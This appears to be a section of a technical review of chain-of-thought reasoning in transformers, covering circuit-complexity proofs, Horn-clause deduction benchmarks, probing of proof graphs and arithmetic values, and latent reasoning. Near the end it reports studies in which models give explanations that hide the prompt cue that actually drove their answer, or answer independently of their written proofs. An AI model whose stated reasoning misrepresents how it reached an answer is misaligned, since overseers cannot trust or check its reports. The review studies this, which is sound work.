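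Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, with T written tokens, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can. The transformer needs only a constant number of bits per number and vectors whose length grows with log n, where n is the input length. Roughly, it writes the value of one gate at a time. This result is closer to proof graphs, since a rule with several premises works like an AND gate and several rules for the same conclusion work like an OR gate. However, the weights may differ for each input length, so the theorem doesn't provide one model for theories of every size.

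In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't directly evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's length. They also prove that a transformer of constant size can solve both kinds of problem by writing out the steps. The first result assumes that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, the class of problems that circuits with about log n levels of two-input gates can solve.

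All three results depend on the words the model writes. As the theory section explained, even polynomially many blank tokens leave a fixed-layer model in TC⁰, because they carry no information from the last layer back to the first.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Kim and Suzuki (2025) study training on one task, deciding whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. They prove that gradient training needs a great many updates if the training data contain only the final answers, but that a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single update if the data also include the intermediate results.

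The limits on deduction steps therefore apply only to a single forward pass. When a model writes at length, what it can prove depends instead on how much text it can handle and how reliably it chooses and carries out each step.

### Direct and written answers in open models

Vompa and Tammet gave open models of about 30 billion parameters the same Horn-clause problems with two different prompts. They instructed the models to write out every step, in up to 10,000 tokens, in one prompt and to give only the conclusion in the other. Both prompts included one solved example.

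On truth-first problems, direct answers were at chance from proof depth 2 onwards. With written steps, Qwen3 stayed above 90% on both truth-first and rules-first problems up to proof depth 6, the greatest depth tested. A model of this size has dozens of layers, so it can't have run out of layers at the second inference. Ordinary training apparently doesn't teach these models to chain rules without writing out the steps, even for short proofs.

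Direct answers did somewhat better on rules-first problems, where accuracy fell below 70% beyond proof depth 2. The number of times the query appears could explain the difference, since it helps predict the answer in rules-first problems but hardly at all in truth-first ones.

The direct prompt may be a slightly unfair test because it opens, like the other prompt, by telling the model to build a forward-chaining proof and derive new facts, but then forbids any intermediate steps. However, Mehrafarin and Konstas found a similar gap with different prompts. In a task called Web of Lies, the model reads a chain of statements about who lies and has to work out whether the last person is telling the truth. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51% when answering directly, which is about chance, and 92% with written steps. Qwen2.5-7B scored 58% and 95%.

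Writing out steps helps less when a problem's difficulty doesn't come from chaining deductions. Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested puzzles that describe the order of several objects in a few clues. Writing out steps raised Llama's accuracy from 51% to 74% with three objects, but only from 30% to 42% with seven. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain with seven objects was two percentage points. A single clue often doesn't fix any object's position, so there may be no obvious next conclusion to write.

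### Longer proofs in purpose-trained models

As the section on behavioural tests showed, Vompa and Tammet's own models extrapolated better to proof depths 7 to 12 on truth-first problems with up to 30 symbols when they wrote out their steps. The next table gives accuracy in per cent at those depths for the other kinds of problem.

| Problems | 8 layers, direct | 8 layers, written | 128 layers, direct | 128 layers, written |
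|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first, up to 30 symbols | 72.9 | 96.8 | 98.5 | 99.4 |
| Rules-first, up to 60 symbols | 74.9 | 75.2 | 88.9 | 81.0 |
| Truth-first, up to 60 symbols | 55.4 | 60.8 | 78.0 | 83.0 |
| Truth-first with more cycles, up to 30 symbols | 82.8 | 98.8 | 90.9 | 99.5 |
| Truth-first with more cycles, up to 60 symbols | 73.5 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 91.8 |

Models do better when they write the steps out in nine of the ten comparisons. With 8 layers and up to 30 symbols, the advantage is large, at 24 points on rules-first problems. The 8-layer model can write out a twelfth step, although it can't fit twelve rounds of forward chaining into one pass.

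The exception is the 128-layer model on large rules-first problems, where direct answers score about eight points higher. With 8 layers, writing still helps on larger problems, but by much less. The likely reason is the length of the proofs. The models learned to write down every conclusion they derive, relevant or not, until they reach the query or nothing new follows. In training, a proof could contain at most 30 conclusions, but with 60 symbols it can contain twice as many. Writing handles deeper proofs by making the text longer, and these models were not trained on texts of that length.

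Vompa and Tammet sorted the errors in written proofs into conclusions that don't follow and conclusions the model missed. Full attention over the problem reduced both kinds. Conclusions that don't follow were more common than missed ones when training left out the altered copies, and about equally common when training included them.

They also trained their best models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. The standard method, GRPO, did not meaningfully improve accuracy on unfamiliar problems, even when valid steps earned extra reward. Another method, FlowRL, made the models miss more deductions as proof depth increased.

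### Choosing the next step

The network still has to compute each written inference internally, and choosing which inference to make seems to be the hard part. Nguyen and colleagues measured the probability that four models gave to each token of a correct written proof, and counted a token as uncertain if its probability was below 0.8. Most of the uncertain tokens determined which premise to use, whether to add another, or which rule to apply. The models usually gave high probability to the notation and to the conclusion that follows from a chosen rule.

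The premise a model selects must already be known, be used by some applicable rule, and come next in the search order that the prompt's examples follow. On problems with 8 to 18 facts and rules, Qwen3-8B got about 65% of the inference steps right and Llama 3.1 8B about 50%. The reference proofs follow one search order, so some of the steps counted as errors may be valid but out of order.

Choosing which step to write next can itself require looking ahead, as in the tree model that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed. Each step in the path it writes is easy, but choosing that step may require a long search in a single pass. A proof that lists everything derivable avoids the search but is longer.

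### Recovering the proof graph as the model writes

Zhong and colleagues repeated their probing while models wrote, stopping the text at up to 16 points, from 0 to 8,192 tokens. At each point they rebuilt the proof graph in two ways, by appending each proof statement to the text so far, as in their main experiment, and by using the places where the model itself had mentioned the statement.

On ProofWriter, Qwen3-14B's correct and incorrect attempts started with similar scores. As the model wrote, the scores of the rebuilt graphs kept rising in attempts that ended with the right answer and stayed relatively flat in those that failed. The similar starting scores make it unlikely that the failed problems simply had graphs that were harder to recover.

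The score also varied with model size. It stayed low and almost flat in Qwen3-0.6B, rose modestly in Qwen3-1.7B, and kept improving in the three larger versions. Among the 4-billion-parameter versions, the base model answered early and its score barely changed, while the score of the version trained for long reasoning improved well before its answers became correct.

Zhong and colleagues interpret these results as the model gradually organising the proof internally. A simpler explanation is that the probe picks up links between statements from the text the model has already written, such as "Fiona is cold, so she is green". Successful attempts are likely to contain more such sentences from the correct proof. The baselines from the main experiment don't rule this out, because they don't measure how much of the graph can be recovered from the model's own text.

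The claim that the graph score is an early sign of correct answers has a similar weakness. An attempt counts as correct only after the model has written its answer, which comes last, so any score that increases with the amount of relevant text will rise before then.

One control would run the same text through another model, such as Qwen3-0.6B for text written by Qwen3-14B, and train the probes on that model's hidden states. If the graphs improved just as much, most of the information would be in the text. A second control would score only statements that the model hasn't written yet. If "Fiona is red" already had its correct place in the graph when the text had only reached "Fiona is young", the hidden states would contain information about a step the model hadn't written yet.

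The results also don't directly show whether later layers hold deeper inferences, because they come from the best layer at each point and the layers can reuse every conclusion already in the text.

### Sub-answers before and during the written steps

Arithmetic allows a cleaner test of whether a model has computed a value before writing it, because each intermediate value is a single digit. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models wrote out the steps, including B = 5 and then A = 6. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every variable, token position and layer, and looked for the first position where a probe exceeded 90% accuracy.

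They found that values needing one calculation were decodable before the model wrote anything, while values needing two or three became decodable only during the written steps.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) then published a revised version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, in which that division no longer appears. The table gives each version's best probe accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B before the written steps, in per cent.

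| Problem | Value | Calculations needed | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 99.7 | 50.5 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | A | 2 | 54.7 | 17.9 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 99.8 | 50.6 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | B | 2 | 49.0 | 22.6 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | A | 3 | 25.1 | 18.1 |

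A change to the probes' data probably explains the difference. In the 2026 version, an expression such as 2 + 3 never appears in both the training and the test problems. The earlier description only rules out whole problems appearing in both. Only 110 expressions have a single-digit result, so with 10,000 training problems a probe could have been trained on each one dozens of times and memorised that 2 + 3 goes with 5. It would then score almost perfectly even if the model had never added the numbers.

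The remaining 50% is still well above guessing, but a linear probe can do some addition by itself. Suppose the hidden state encodes two numbers, a and b, and the probe gives each digit s the score 2s(a + b) − s². For any particular s, this score is a weighted sum of a and b plus a constant, so a linear probe can compute it. The score is highest when s = a + b. So even moderate accuracy on new expressions wouldn't prove that the model had worked out B.

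The 17.9% for A is probably no better than the score from always naming the most common digit. Five of the nine models tested scored exactly 17.8%, which suggests a common floor.

The two versions also differ on values the answer doesn't need. In the 2024 version, probes decoded an irrelevant variable with 99.1% accuracy before the written steps, and Kudo and colleagues concluded that the model calculates everything first. In the 2026 version, the accuracy was 43.7%, and they suggest that the model skips unnecessary work.

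As the model writes out the steps of the three-calculation problem, probe accuracy for each of C, B and A passes 90% only at the equation where the model writes that value, though it starts rising a few tokens earlier. This is expected if the model computes each step just before writing it. Because the three values appear at successive positions in the text, their order doesn't show whether the model computes them in successive layers.

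### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some models can take extra passes without writing words. They feed a hidden vector back in as the next input, so they don't have to reduce each result to a token. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* examines CODI, one method for training such models. CODI trains the same model both to write out the steps and to answer after six hidden vectors. Training rewards the right answer and pulls the hidden state just before the answer towards the state the model reaches there after writing out the steps.

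The task starts from a number and repeatedly multiplies by the next input and adds 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. In a three-layer model, the logit lens and linear probes revealed the intermediate value in two-step problems and both in three-step problems. In problems with four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate values were reliably visible.

The arithmetic is part of the reason. Multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50, so the answer no longer depends on much of the earlier calculation. If the inputs are random, the first number has no effect on the answer in about a quarter of four-step problems. This is rare with a prime number in place of 50. With a prime, the model did worse, and the intermediate values became faint or disappeared.

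The early steps of a proof don't usually become irrelevant in this way, so the limit of four may not carry over to deduction. But the study shows that extra passes don't guarantee a full sequence of steps. A model trained on written proofs has to produce every conclusion, whereas CODI doesn't require any vector to hold a particular value.

The model didn't always use readable values, either. In two-step problems, the intermediate value was readable at all six vectors. After a change to the second input, restoring the original hidden states at the first two vectors recovered many answers, but restoring them at later vectors recovered none.

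### Written states that supply a direct answer

Mehrafarin and Konstas tested whether a single hidden state from written reasoning can replace the full text of that reasoning. They copied the state from a late layer into the same layer at the last token of a direct-answer prompt. On average across 25 tasks, 17% of the copied states produced the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen2.5-7B.

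For each question, they then averaged the hidden states that worked, subtracted half the average of those that didn't, and rotated the direct prompt's hidden state toward the resulting direction. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached with written steps. It wrote 19 tokens on average instead of 197.

The researchers used the right answer to sort the states, so these directions depend on knowing it. On a yes-or-no question, choosing whatever pushes the model towards "yes" when "yes" is correct would also raise accuracy. Averaging the directions over a whole task brought no gain, and the model still wrote short calculations where it needed them. The experiment therefore shows that one vector can carry what is needed to reach an answer, but not that the model could have found that vector without writing first.

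### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A model may write a correct proof without having used it to reach its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the examples in a prompt so that the right option was always "(A)". Models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions and gave explanations that didn't mention the pattern.

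*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tests how much a model's answer depends on its written steps, using PrOntoQA, a set of deduction problems about invented categories. The researchers put a wrong entity into one written step, cut off everything after it, and measured how much the right answer's lead over the alternatives changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the lead shrank by 84% on average. In Gemma 2 9B, which answered 99% of the problems correctly, it grew by 52%.

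Llama's loss may come partly from the missing steps and not only from the error, since the test doesn't separate the two. Gemma's result is harder to explain if the model relies on its written proof. Gemma may have deduced the answer in one pass or used a cue, and its text wouldn't show which.

In the arithmetic problems, the answers did follow the written steps. Kudo and colleagues copied hidden states from a problem with B = 2 + 3 into a run on a second problem with B = 2 + 4. When the model then wrote its own steps, it always gave the answer to the first problem. When they forced it to keep the second problem's steps, with B = 6, it always gave the second problem's answer, so the hidden states affected the result only through what the model wrote.

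The objection is strongest for problems that a model can answer directly. On truth-first problems beyond proof depth 1, open models guessed when they wrote no steps, so the written steps must contribute something when Qwen3 uses them and gets over 90% right. But each sentence doesn't necessarily record one inference.

One could check this for Fiona by deleting "Fiona is smart" as soon as the model writes it and preventing the model from writing it again. If the model still concludes "Fiona is red" next, it must have either made two inferences without writing down the first or relied on a shortcut. Probing the layers of that pass for "smart" could help distinguish these explanations.
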